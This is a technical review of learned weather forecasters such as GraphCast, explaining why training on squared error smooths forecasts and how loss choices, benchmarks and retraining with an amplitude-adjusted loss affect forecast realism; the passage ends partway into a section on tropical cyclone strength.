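# Proxy objectives in learned forecasters: when a better score is not a better forecast

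## What a learned forecaster is trained on, scored on and wanted for

A learned forecaster is a computer model that predicts how a physical system will change, using rules learned from past data instead of equations written by scientists. The best-known examples predict the weather up to two weeks ahead. Others imitate the climate over decades, or the flow of air or water around an object. Developers train such a model by minimising a loss function, a number that measures how far the model's predictions fall from a record of what happened. Users usually want something more specific, such as a storm of the right strength, a simulated climate without a spurious drift, or a sound basis for deciding whether to evacuate a town. The target property is what the user wants, and a proxy objective is the number that developers optimise or report in its place. A model can improve on the proxy while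 the target property stays the same or gets worse.

### How a learned model makes a forecast

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, has a typical design (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). Its neural network takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state covers the globe with about a million grid points, a quarter of a degree apart. Each point has 227 numbers: temperature, wind, humidity and similar quantities at 37 levels of the atmosphere, plus five quantities at the surface. The network produces about 236 million numbers at every step. Training sets the network's 36.7 million parameters. A program runs the network on past states, computes the loss against the state that followed, and shifts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this over 39 years of historical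 data.

One step covers only six hours. For a ten-day forecast the network runs forty times, and each run after the first takes the previous output as its input. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. Fluid simulators work the same way. *Neural Latent Arbitrary Lagrangian-Eulerian Grids for Fluid-Solid Interaction* (2026) separates single-step prediction, where the model always receives the true current state, from autoregressive simulation, where it receives the true state once and its own predictions after that. The second task is harder because small one-step errors re-enter as inputs and accumulate, as *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (2026) points out, and the model ends up working from states unlike those in its training data.

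Developers respond by including part of the rollout in the loss. The simulator in *Learning Stiffness Dependent Fluid Structure Dynamics from Coarse Flow Representations* (2026) predicts a fluid and a solid structure in it. Its loss adds the squared errors for the fluid and the structure, first over four successive predictions and later over eight. Lam and colleagues lengthened GraphCast's training rollout from one step to twelve, or three days, which is still much shorter than a ten-day forecast.

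### Physics, ensembles and the reference record

The older method, numerical weather prediction, solves the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics on a grid, with approximate formulas for processes such as clouds that are too small for the grid. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose grid points are about 9 km apart. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) contrasts physics-based models, which deduce tomorrow's weather from known laws, with learned models, which first induce their rules from data. People cannot read those induced rules directly, so the forecasts themselves need closer examination.

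Both methods need a starting state, and nobody can measure the whole atmosphere at once. Forecasting centres therefore blend recent observations with a short earlier forecast, a procedure called data assimilation. A reanalysis applies one such system to past decades. ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis gives hourly states from 1940 onwards on a 31 km grid, and most learned weather models train on it. ERA5 is a very good reconstruction, but part of it is model output. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues give an example in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*. When storm Egon struck northern France in January 2017, the strongest gust in ERA5 was 32.7 metres per second, while the strongest observed gust was 40.6. A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would reproduce that shortfall too. ECMWF expects to publish the first data from ERA5's successor, ERA6, towards the end of 2027.

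The atmosphere is also chaotic. Small errors in the starting state grow, so what we know today is compatible with many different futures. A deterministic forecast gives a single predicted state. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution, often as an ensemble, a set of possible states. ECMWF's ensemble consists of one control forecast and 50 more from slightly altered starting states. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) remarks that the average of those forecasts is not a realistic forecast, yet often does very well on deterministic error measures.

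### Loss, score and target property

A learned forecaster's training loss, benchmark score and target property are easy to confuse. The optimiser reduces the training loss. Researchers compute the benchmark score afterwards, on data the model has not seen, to compare the model with others. The target property is what someone wants the forecast for.

GraphCast's loss is a weighted mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecast and truth. In simplified form it is

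$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\operatorname{mean}_{j}\; w_j\,(\hat{x}_{n,j}-x_{n,j})^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{n,j}$ is the predicted value of quantity $j$ after $n$ steps, $x_{n,j}$ is the ERA5 value, and $w_j$ is a fixed weight. WeatherBench 2 is a public benchmark for global forecasts, which Rasp and colleagues designed to follow the practice of operational weather centres. For most variables its main deterministic score is the root mean squared error,

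$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_{t,i}\; a_i\,(f_{t,i}-o_{t,i})^2},$$

with $f$ the forecast, $o$ the ERA5 value, $t$ the time, and $a_i$ a weight for the area of grid cell $i$.

The two formulas differ in small ways. The benchmark scores each variable and lead time separately, on a coarser grid, and takes a square root, which never changes which of two models has the lower error. It also uses forecasts from 2020, a year the developers kept out of training. So a training run that lowers the loss will also lower the score if the gain carries over to a new year. Gains can fail to carry over, so a low RMSE is good evidence that a network has learned something general about the atmosphere, but it is much weaker evidence about any property that squared error does not measure.

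Physics-based models have no training loss of this kind, which makes it awkward to compare them with learned models. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, illustrate the difficulty with simulated weather whose probabilities they know exactly. They issue several forecasts from the same information, including the mean of the possible outcomes, the median, and the 90th percentile, which the outcome exceeds one time in ten. The mean has the lowest RMSE, at 7.58 against 7.75 for the median and 12.46 for the 90th percentile. The median has the lowest absolute error, and the 90th percentile does best on a score designed for that percentile. Because the forecasts all contain the same information, the rankings reflect only how well each forecast matches the score. A developer who knows the score in advance can train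 for it. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, extend the objection to extremes, where a squared error with extra weight on extreme events still arguably favours models trained to predict the mean.

For ensembles the standard measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

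where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution and $Y$ is the outcome. The first term grows with distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. On average the score is lowest when the forecast distribution is the true one. Loss and score can coincide here too. ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS model trains on the CRPS itself, as Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, note.

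Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that no set of metrics can fully describe a good forecast. In WeatherBench 2, they score rainfall by category (dry, light or heavy) because RMSE strongly favours unrealistically smooth rain maps. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, list the benchmark as covering error and probability scores but not conservation laws, physical balances between variables or power spectra, which measure how much a field varies at each spatial scale. The listing is a little harsh about spectra, since Rasp and colleagues do compute them, but they leave spectra out of the headline scores, which are the ones most model comparisons quote.

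### What makes a forecast good

Meteorologists were arguing about target properties long before machine learning. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three types of goodness. Consistency is the agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the agreement between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit people gain by using the forecast in their decisions.

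A forecast's value does not always match its quality. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which advises the World Meteorological Organization, gives the example of a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. The model would score poorly on most standard measures, although a forecaster writing a public warning might find it very useful. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality and almost no value. The group also lists nine attributes of quality from Murphy's work, including bias, reliability and sharpness. RMSE measures one of them, accuracy. Murphy warned that value may not rise steadily with quality unless one takes the many aspects of quality into account. In a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Murphy called leaving out uncertainty, as deterministic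 forecasts do, "an extreme form of inconsistency".

Ben-Bouallègue adapts this scheme to learned models and distinguishes three types of realism, each with its own test. Functional realism is closeness to the outcome on a given occasion, and verification measures it with a score such as RMSE. Structural realism is statistical consistency, meaning that over many cases forecasts should have the same mean, variability and spatial detail as observations. It is measured with diagnostics, commonly including effective resolution, the smallest spatial scale at which a forecast has a realistic amount of variation. The threshold for "realistic" varies between papers. Kasteleyn and colleagues require a forecast to keep half of the reference energy, while Subich and colleagues require three quarters. Physical realism is compatibility with the laws of nature. Ben-Bouallègue calls its test falsification,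 because one impossible feature, such as negative rainfall, is enough to reject a forecast.

The three types form a hierarchy for perfect forecasts. A forecast that always equals the outcome is also statistically consistent and physically possible. A forecast drawn from exactly the same distribution as the weather is always physically possible, but it will often miss the actual outcome. A forecast that obeys physical law may match neither the outcome nor the weather's distribution.

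The hierarchy is of little help with real forecasts, which are never perfect. Correcting a deterministic forecast's average error lowers its squared error, but raising its variability to a natural level can increase that error, so functional and structural realism may conflict. Diagnostics compare only a few statistics, so a field can have the right power spectrum and still contain something that no atmosphere would produce. Which type of realism matters most depends on the use. Closeness to the outcome may matter most for tomorrow's temperature, while a climate projection depends far more on physical consistency, because it has to hold under conditions outside the training data.

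### Three forms of mismatch

A proxy objective can fail its target property in more than one way, and the remedies differ.

A proxy has a wrong optimum when the forecast that scores best on it lacks the target property. The standard example is squared error, which is lowest for the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes that are possible given what is known. That average is smoother than any real weather map. A sharp forecast also risks the double penalty, in which a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it occurred and where it was forecast. More data or a larger network will not fix a wrong optimum, since better training only brings the model closer to it.

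A property is undetermined if models with equal proxy scores differ widely in it. GraphCast's winds become too weak on average as the forecast lengthens, but Rasp and colleagues found no such bias in Pangu-Weather, another learned model with low RMSE. GraphCast's errors are somewhat lower, so the two models' scores match only roughly. The remedy here is to measure the property directly and use that measurement to choose between models.

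Overoptimisation means that the target property first improves and then worsens as optimisation of the proxy continues. Subich and colleagues tracked the sharpness of forecasts from a coarse version of GraphCast during training. At a scale of about 400 km, the forecasts first became smoother, then gradually sharpened as the network learned to predict that scale. When training moved on to rollouts of up to three days, the longer forecasts became smoother again. The example is imperfect because a longer rollout changes the loss as well as prolonging the training, but it resembles Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise for it. Stopping training earlier can help where overoptimisation occurs.

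Several kinds of evidence bear on these mismatches. A mathematical derivation can show which forecast is best under a given loss, but not how close a trained network comes to it. Experiments that change the loss while keeping the network and data fixed give the best evidence of cause, but usually for only one model at a time. Audits of published forecasts show how widespread a fault is across models, but the models differ in so many ways that the cause often remains unclear. Case studies of single storms can reveal failures that disappear in a global average, but a handful of storms is a small sample. Literature surveys can reveal a weak baseline or flawed reference shared by many papers, which no single experiment would show.

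## Theory: what squared error asks a model to predict

Suppose a storm will strike one of two towns tomorrow, each with probability one half, and raise the wind there by 20 metres per second. A forecast that places the full storm in one town has no error if it picks the right town. If it picks the wrong one, it is off by 20 in both towns, for a total squared error of 800, so its expected squared error is 400. A forecast of no storm also has a squared error of 400. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an extra 10 metres per second in both towns, which gives 200 whichever town is hit, even though that outcome is impossible.

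The error of 800 is twice that of a forecast that omits the storm, which is an example of the double penalty. The impossible forecast has a low error because the conditional mean always minimizes expected squared error.

### Why the conditional mean scores best

Let $Y$ be the outcome, $x$ everything the forecaster knows, and $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$ the conditional mean. For any forecast $f(x)$, write the error $Y-f(x)$ as $(Y-m(x))+(m(x)-f(x))$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because for a given $x$ the outcome lies above its own mean as much as below it. That leaves

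$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(x))^2\mid x\big]=\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)+\big(m(x)-f(x)\big)^2 .$$

The first term is the spread of the possible outcomes, which no forecast can change. The second is zero only when the forecast equals the conditional mean.

The training data contain only one outcome for each state of the atmosphere, because each day's weather happened only once. They do contain many roughly similar states with different outcomes, and the prediction with the lowest average squared error over these states is close to the mean of those outcomes. The fixed weights in GraphCast's loss do not change this optimum, because each term of the loss is lowest at its own conditional mean. The weights matter only where the network cannot minimize every term at once.

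### How much to shrink an uncertain forecast

Subich and colleagues work out the consequence for a single variable, as the first step towards an adjusted loss. Measure the outcome $Y$ as a departure from its long-term average, in units that give it a variance of one. Let the forecast $X$ have amplitude $s$ (its standard deviation) and correlation $r$ with the outcome. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big]=s^2+1-2sr=(s-r)^2+1-r^2 .$$

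The error is lowest at $s=r$, so a forecaster who wants a low MSE should shrink the forecast to match its correlation with the truth.

| Correlation $r$ | Full amplitude ($s=1$) | Shrunken ($s=r$) | Flat average ($s=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

When the weather is highly predictable, shrinking a forecast toward the long-term average barely reduces its mean squared error. At a correlation of 0.6 between forecast and outcome, shrinking cuts the error by a fifth. Below a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with realistic amplitude has a higher error than predicting the long-term average every day.

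Shrinking can also reverse a ranking. A model with a correlation of 0.6 and full amplitude has an error of 0.80, while a model with a correlation of 0.5, shrunk to an amplitude of 0.5, has an error of 0.75. The second model has the better score even though its forecasts contain less information about the coming weather. Ben-Bouallègue calls the underlying conflict the accuracy versus activity trade-off, where activity is the size of a forecast's departures from the long-term average.

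Meteorologists had this formula long before they had neural networks. Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, trace a nearly equivalent version to a 1989 paper by Murphy and Epstein, and give it a geometric form. The forecast departure and the true departure are two sides of a triangle, the error is the third side, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the first two. They then split the error into a part along the true departure, which they call information error, and a part at right angles to it, the noise error. In the units used above,

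$$\text{MSE}=(1-sr)^2+s^2(1-r^2),$$

with the squared information error first. At a correlation of 0.6, shrinking the forecast lowers the noise error from 0.80 to 0.48 but raises the information error from 0.40 to 0.64. The total falls although the forecast now captures less of the real departure.

ECMWF's ensemble behaves this way. For ten-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, Bonavita and Geer find that the ensemble mean has a correlation with the truth above 0.7, against about 0.6 for the single control forecast. But the control forecast scores higher on their measure of information, 626 to 549. The ensemble mean has almost exactly the lowest error possible for its correlation, as the theory predicts for an average over possible futures.

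The trade-off also complicates the development of physics-based models. When ECMWF reduced the excessive vertical mixing in its model's stratosphere, some RMSE scores for winds outside the tropics fell and others rose. Bonavita and Geer show that the increases came from noise error, largely because the new version had more variable and more realistic winds. A centre that judged the change by RMSE alone might have rejected it.

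The name "information error" is slightly misleading. Dividing the shrunken forecast by 0.6 brings its information error back from 0.64 to 0.40 without adding any information about the weather. The measure is useful for detecting damping, but it does not isolate the information available to a user who knows how to rescale the forecast.

### Why fine scales fade first

A weather map is a sum of waves of many lengths. On a globe these waves are spherical harmonics, and the wavenumber $k$ is roughly the number of wavelengths that fit around the Earth. Squared error splits exactly into a sum over them:

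$$\text{MSE}=\sum_k\Big[P_k^{f}+P_k^{o}-2\sqrt{P_k^{f}P_k^{o}}\;C_k\Big].$$

Here $P_k^{f}$ and $P_k^{o}$ are the power of the forecast and of the outcome at wavenumber $k$, and the coherence $C_k$ is the correlation between forecast and outcome at that scale. Each term has the same form as in the one-variable case, with $\sqrt{P_k^{f}/P_k^{o}}$ in place of $s$ and $C_k$ in place of $r$. The best amplitude at each scale is therefore the true amplitude multiplied by the coherence.

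Small features lose their predictability before large ones. A forecast may place a jet stream correctly five days ahead but be unable to predict the showers beneath it. Coherence therefore falls first at short wavelengths, and the forecast that minimizes MSE is smoothest there. Subich and colleagues also attribute smoothing to training, because conventional networks learn to damp fine scales faster than they learn to predict them.

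In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) prove a companion result, that the energy missing from the conditional mean at each scale equals the variance that the starting state leaves undetermined. They then ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates. After one day, the forecasts had nearly the same spectrum as ERA5. By day five, the models that Garg and colleagues class as MSE-trained had lost more than half their energy at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day fifteen they had lost as much at about 1,300 km. Three models trained with other kinds of loss functions kept their fine-scale energy.

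The seven models in the MSE group have very different architectures, so the loss is a more likely cause than the network design. The comparison is weaker as a test of the exact equality, because Garg and colleagues did not measure the undetermined variance separately. Their grouping is also doubtful for Pangu-Weather, which they list as trained on squared error. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's official versions as trained on absolute error.

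Garg and colleagues also put a price on misplacing a feature. If the forecast shifts a wave of amplitude $A$ and wavenumber $\ell$ by an angle $\Delta\theta$, the error is

$$\text{MSE}=A^2\big[1-\cos(\ell\,\Delta\theta)\big]\approx\tfrac12A^2\ell^2\Delta\theta^2 ,$$

where the approximation needs a shift much shorter than the wavelength. They calculate that a 50 km error costs 1,600 times as much for a convective system with $\ell=200$ as for a planetary wave with $\ell=5$. That factor is $(200/5)^2$, from the approximate form. But a wave with $\ell=200$ is only 200 km long, so 50 km is already a quarter of its length and the approximation overshoots. The exact cosine gives a factor of about 1,300.

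This correction hardly affects the argument, but the exact formula also changes the shift at which smoothing starts to lower MSE. Omitting the wave gives an MSE of $A^2/2$. A full-strength forecast has a higher MSE than that once the shift exceeds one sixth of a wavelength, where the correlation between the two waves drops below one half. Garg and colleagues put the threshold at about half a wavelength. For the 200 km wave, the exact formula gives 33 km instead of 100 km, so leaving out small features lowers MSE at considerably smaller shifts than they suggest. At a shift of 50 km, keeping the wave gives twice the MSE of omitting it.

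### The lead times in the loss

These results assume that a model predicts the target lead time in a single step. GraphCast forecasts in six-hour steps, and its loss covers only the first three days. For this case, Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025) find in *On the effective resolution of AI weather models* that an ideal, perfectly trained model follows the mean of the predictive distribution over the lead times included in its loss.

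*On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, by Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, argues that the ideal model predicts the expected next state. A physics-based ensemble can approximate the distribution over which that expectation is taken. Waves that the starting state does not determine differ between ensemble members, so they cancel in the average and leave a smoother field.

Minimising a loss that covers only the next six hours therefore requires little smoothing, since few waves become unpredictable so soon. Extending the loss to three days requires much more, which fits what Subich and colleagues saw when they lengthened the rollouts in GraphCast's training. Errors beyond the third day don't count towards the loss, so training doesn't move those later forecasts towards the mean for their day. A ten-day GraphCast forecast may well be sharper than the true ten-day mean,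 while still being smoother than any real weather.

In *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models*, Selz, Allen and colleagues (2026) make the weaker claim that the ideal model "approximately follows" the mean. This seems right, because one network has to serve every step of the rollout, and the prediction that scores best at one step need not be the best starting point for the next. Selz and colleagues compare the argument with forecasts from several models, including GraphCast and four versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps from one to 24 hours.

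### One number from a distribution

A single-valued forecast of something uncertain summarizes a distribution, which can be summarized in many ways. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, uses the statistical term "functional" for a summary such as the mean, the median or a quantile. An error measure is consistent for a functional if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting it. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median. Measures for other quantiles penalize errors more on one side than on the other.

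Gneiting uses a simulation to show how badly an unmatched measure can mislead. Three people predict a volatile asset price on 100,000 days. The statistician knows how the price arises and reports its conditional mean, while the optimist always says 5 and the pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist scores 0.96 and beats the statistician's 0.97, even though the pessimist's forecast contains no information. The optimist wins on relative error, which divides each error by the forecast. If the statistician had known that the forecasts would be judged on absolute error, she could have reported the conditional median and scored 0.86.

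Gneiting recommends announcing the error measure in advance or telling forecasters which functional to report. Squared error was the usual choice in meteorology well before learned models arrived. Gneiting counted 63 forecasting papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*, and 58 of them used squared error.

His analysis also rules out some easy fixes for smoothing. Under mild conditions, every measure that is consistent for the mean is a Bregman function, and squared error is the most familiar of these. Replacing it with another Bregman function would weight errors differently, but the optimal forecast would still be the mean.

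Absolute error is minimized by predicting the median, which can be worse than predicting the mean. Suppose a storm will strike one of five towns, each equally likely. Each town has only a one-in-five chance of a storm, so the median forecast is no storm in any of them. The mean, which minimizes squared error, would at least show a weak storm in each town.

Some functionals have no consistent error measure. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, which in finance is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. A developer who wanted a network to report the average severity of the worst storms would therefore have no matching error measure to train it on.

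### The case for a smooth forecast

Training on squared error teaches a network to predict the mean, so a network that returns the mean is working correctly. The mean is also the best forecast for a user whose losses grow with the square of the error. On this view, the mistake is to read the mean as a picture of tomorrow's weather, or to score it against a physics-based forecast that represents one possible outcome. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues use this kind of mismatch to help defend AI models in the dispute over extremes (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, 2026).

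The same mismatch can inflate AI models' scores in ordinary benchmarks. Selz and colleagues show that a lower effective resolution improves mean-square scores by itself, especially at long lead times, because it reduces the double penalty. To compare the forecasts more fairly, they adjust the spectra before scoring so that the physics-based forecast is as smooth as the AI forecast. GraphCast's developers had made a similar check with optimally blurred forecasts and, as Subich and colleagues report, concluded that smoothing did not explain all of the model's lead.

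Gneiting and colleagues instead convert each model's single-valued forecasts into probability forecasts and score those with the CRPS. They use the same statistical method for every model and fit it to the same outcomes they use for scoring. Consistently stretching or shrinking a model's output does not change its score, so damping the values does not improve it. GraphCast still beats ECMWF's HRES on this measure.

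Bonavita and Geer's results are more mixed. By information error, GraphCast keeps a lead of about 12 hours at 500 hPa. For temperature two metres above the ground, ECMWF's forecasts are as good or better, and much of GraphCast's lead in RMSE comes from reduced activity. They used ECMWF's own analysis as the truth, which may help ECMWF's forecasts a little. *Leveraging scale dependent accuracy measures for a fair comparison* (Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues, 2026) begins to apply the same split at each spatial scale. Together, the comparisons suggest that GraphCast predicts the large-scale flow better than HRES, and that RMSE exaggerates its lead near the ground.

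The defence of smooth forecasts is limited because the measure that Gneiting and colleagues propose evaluates only one quantity in one place at a time. It can show that a forecast contains useful information about the wind in each of the two towns, but not whether the map depicts one strong storm or two weak ones.

Means can also cause errors when a user puts them into a further calculation. The power in wind grows with the cube of its speed. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 or 30 metres per second, the average of the cubed speeds is 14,000, while the cube of the average speed is 8,000. An engineer who calculated power from a perfect forecast of the mean speed would underestimate the expected power by more than 40 per cent.

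### How near trained networks come to the optimum

The proof picks out the best forecast among all possible functions of the starting state. A trained network is just one of these functions, found by a finite search on finite data. Garg and colleagues use the standard division of the gap between the two into three parts. Approximation error comes from what the architecture cannot represent, estimation error from limited data and the choice of loss, and optimisation error from training that stops short of the best available parameters. They argue that at current resolutions approximation error contributes much less than estimation error. Nobody can measure the whole gap directly, because the true conditional mean of the atmosphere is unknown.

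The training record of Subich and colleagues is a partial check on this theory. After the first rapid adjustment in training, the amplitude of the 400 km waves in their coarse GraphCast closely followed the waves' coherence, as the theory predicts. The network therefore seems to have damped the waves by the right amount given how well it could predict them.

A network whose forecast amplitude matches its coherence may still be less accurate than it could be, because coherence depends on the network as well as on the atmosphere. If a coherence of 0.5 were attainable at some scale and a network had reached only 0.3, an amplitude of 0.3 would match its coherence, but the forecasts would be smoother than squared error requires. Better training would then sharpen them. A power spectrum alone cannot distinguish this avoidable smoothing from the smoothing that is optimal under squared error. Hassanzadeh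 and colleagues attribute part of the blurring to spectral bias, the difficulty networks have in learning fine scales.

They also give a reason not to blame the loss for every unphysical feature of a learned forecast. In the real atmosphere, very small disturbances grow extremely fast, and the smallest grow fastest. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can predict. AI weather models generally lack it, and one might suspect that training towards a mean removes it.

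To test this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture and MSE loss on Lorenz 96, a simplified chaotic system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, lacked the butterfly effect. When given both kinds of variable at every time step, networks showed rapid, butterfly-like growth of small initial differences, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

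The official versions of Pangu-Weather follow the same pattern. With a 24-hour step, small disturbances grow slowly and forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days, but with a one-hour step, the disturbances grow much faster and forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days. In Lorenz 96 the missing effect therefore comes mainly from gaps in the training data. The Pangu-Weather results support the same explanation less clearly, because its versions are separate networks and ERA5 leaves out the smallest scales at any time step. Generative models that blur very little also lack the effect, so sharper forecasts alone do not produce realistic error growth.

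## Experiments that change only the loss function

The cleanest way to test whether the loss causes smooth forecasts is to change the loss while keeping the network and data fixed. Researchers have done this for global weather, rain over the next hour or two, and airflow over an aircraft.

### Separating amplitude from correlation

Subich and colleagues start from squared error written as a sum over spatial scales, and regroup the contribution of each wavenumber $k$ as

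$$\big(\sqrt{P_k^{f}}-\sqrt{P_k^{o}}\big)^2+2\sqrt{P_k^{f}P_k^{o}}\,(1-C_k).$$

The first part is an amplitude error, which is zero when the forecast varies as much as the real weather at that scale. The second part is a penalty for imperfect correlation, but it also contains the forecast's own power $P_k^{f}$. A network that cannot raise its correlation can therefore still lower the penalty by shrinking the forecast. The adjusted loss closes this route by putting the larger of the two powers in front of the correlation term:

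$$\text{AMSE}=\sum_k\Big[\big(\sqrt{P_k^{f}}-\sqrt{P_k^{o}}\big)^2+2\max(P_k^{f},P_k^{o})\,(1-C_k)\Big].$$

Below the natural amplitude, the correlation penalty no longer depends on the forecast's strength, so shrinking only adds amplitude error. For a single variable with a correlation of 0.6 and a natural amplitude of one, the two losses are:

| Forecast amplitude | MSE | Adjusted MSE |
|---|---|---|
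| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Squared error is lowest at 0.6 and the adjusted loss at 1.0. The adjusted loss has no parameters to tune, and it is zero only for a perfect forecast. The split into scales is essential because, if the adjustment applied to a whole field at once, a network could make up for missing fine detail by exaggerating larger features.

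A loss function can also reasonably target less than full amplitude. In an appendix, Subich and colleagues calculate the amplitude that a likelihood-based measure would favour, and report a minimum of 0.66 times the natural value at a correlation near 0.4. Their formula seems to be missing a factor of one half in front of the logarithm. With that factor restored, the minimum is about 0.87, at a correlation near 0.58, so a likelihood-based loss would damp forecasts much less than they suggest.

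### Retraining GraphCast

Subich and colleagues fine-tuned a public quarter-degree version of GraphCast with the adjusted loss. They trained on ECMWF's analyses (the starting states for HRES) from 2016 to 2021 and kept 2022 for testing. The training forecasts began as single six-hour steps and lengthened in stages to twelve steps, or three days. The fine-tuning took 26.2 GPU-days, whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes roughly a GPU-year.

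Such a short run can work because networks adjust their smoothing quickly. The coarser GraphCast, whose forecasts first became smoother and then partly sharpened, trained on single steps for 300,000 batches. Rollout training, which added a step every 1,000 batches, then smoothed its longer forecasts again in only 11,000 batches, under 4 per cent of the total.

Any extra training might change a model, whatever the loss, so Subich and colleagues repeated the whole retraining schedule with ordinary squared error and again with absolute error. Both versions still smoothed the fine scales too much, although absolute error gave moderately sharper forecasts at wavelengths between about 250 and 1,250 km. Only the adjusted loss kept the fine scales sharp. These control runs are the experiment's best evidence that the loss causes the smoothing.

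The size of the improvement is harder to state, because the two figures used to measure it have different definitions. The abstract says effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, which Garg and colleagues repeat as a "factor-of-eight resolution improvement". The first figure is the wavelength, about 1,250 km, at which the original GraphCast has lost a quarter of the real energy at five days. The retrained model loses little energy at any scale, but in long forecasts noise gives it too much energy at wavelengths below about 160 km, which is where the second figure comes from.

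Neither definition of resolution can be used to compare the two models. A model that only loses energy would always pass a test for excess noise, however blurred its forecasts. The retrained model smooths slightly at intermediate scales and then recovers at finer ones, so its resolution by the lost-energy definition would depend heavily on the cutoff, as Subich and colleagues acknowledge. A ratio of eight doesn't measure the improvement, although the spectra show that it is large.

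An intermediate version, which had completed only the single-step stage of training, had a more serious noise problem. Its excess energy began at about 450 km, and its longer forecasts correlated less well with the weather at every scale. Training over twelve steps removed much of the noise and restored the skill, but caused the slight smoothing at intermediate scales. Subich and colleagues suspect that this smoothing remains because each forecast must also serve as a good input for the next step, a requirement that is not explicit in the loss.

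### RMSE and the lagged ensemble

Restoring the amplitude should raise the RMSE of a single forecast. By the one-variable formula, moving from the best amplitude for squared error to the natural one raises RMSE by 2.6 per cent at a correlation of 0.9 and by 12 per cent at 0.6. Large, predictable features account for most of the error in the first days, so the overall increase should be small at first and grow with lead time.

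Subich and colleagues report the RMSE of an ensemble mean, which hardly changed, but not the RMSE of a single forecast. Their lagged ensemble consists of nine forecasts, started 12 hours apart, that all predict the same moment. Averaging them smooths away much of the misplaced detail, so the double penalty on each forecast largely disappears from the score. A stable RMSE for the mean is therefore weak evidence about the RMSE of a single forecast.

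The lagged ensemble is more useful for testing whether the restored detail responds to the weather. A network could match the right amount of variation by adding much the same noise to every forecast. In that case forecasts from different starting times would not spread apart as they should. Here are the CRPS values at five days, where lower is better:

| GraphCast version | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | Eastward wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
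|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Retrained, squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Retrained, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Retrained, adjusted loss | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

The adjusted loss improves on the original model for three of the four variables. But for geopotential (height times gravity), more than half of the gain also appears in the version retrained on ordinary squared error. Subich and colleagues tabulate results for four variables at three lead times, and the adjusted loss beats squared error in ten of the twelve comparisons. Training on absolute error gives the lowest CRPS in eight of them, even though the resulting forecasts remain too smooth.

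One likely reason for the CRPS gain is that CRPS reduces to absolute error when the forecast is a single value, so training on absolute error is already close to training for the score. The gain is therefore an unconvincing measure of the benefit of sharpness. The sharper forecasts do spread apart more without getting worse, which is evidence against fixed noise. However, a wider spread does not guarantee a better score. The single-step version has the widest spread, but its CRPS for geopotential at five days is 94.7, about 12 per cent worse than the original model's.

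Rainfall forecasts improved little at long lead times and got worse at short ones. Subich and colleagues attribute this to the split into waves, which suits fields that vary smoothly above and below an average, whereas rain is localised and never negative.

### Storm strength without a change in storm position

Tropical cyclones give a sharper test because, in theory, changing the loss function should affect forecasts of a cyclone's strength but not of its track. Winds on scales of thousands of kilometres steer a cyclone, and even a smoothed forecast predicts those winds well. The cyclone's strength depends on much smaller features, which training on squared error suppresses.

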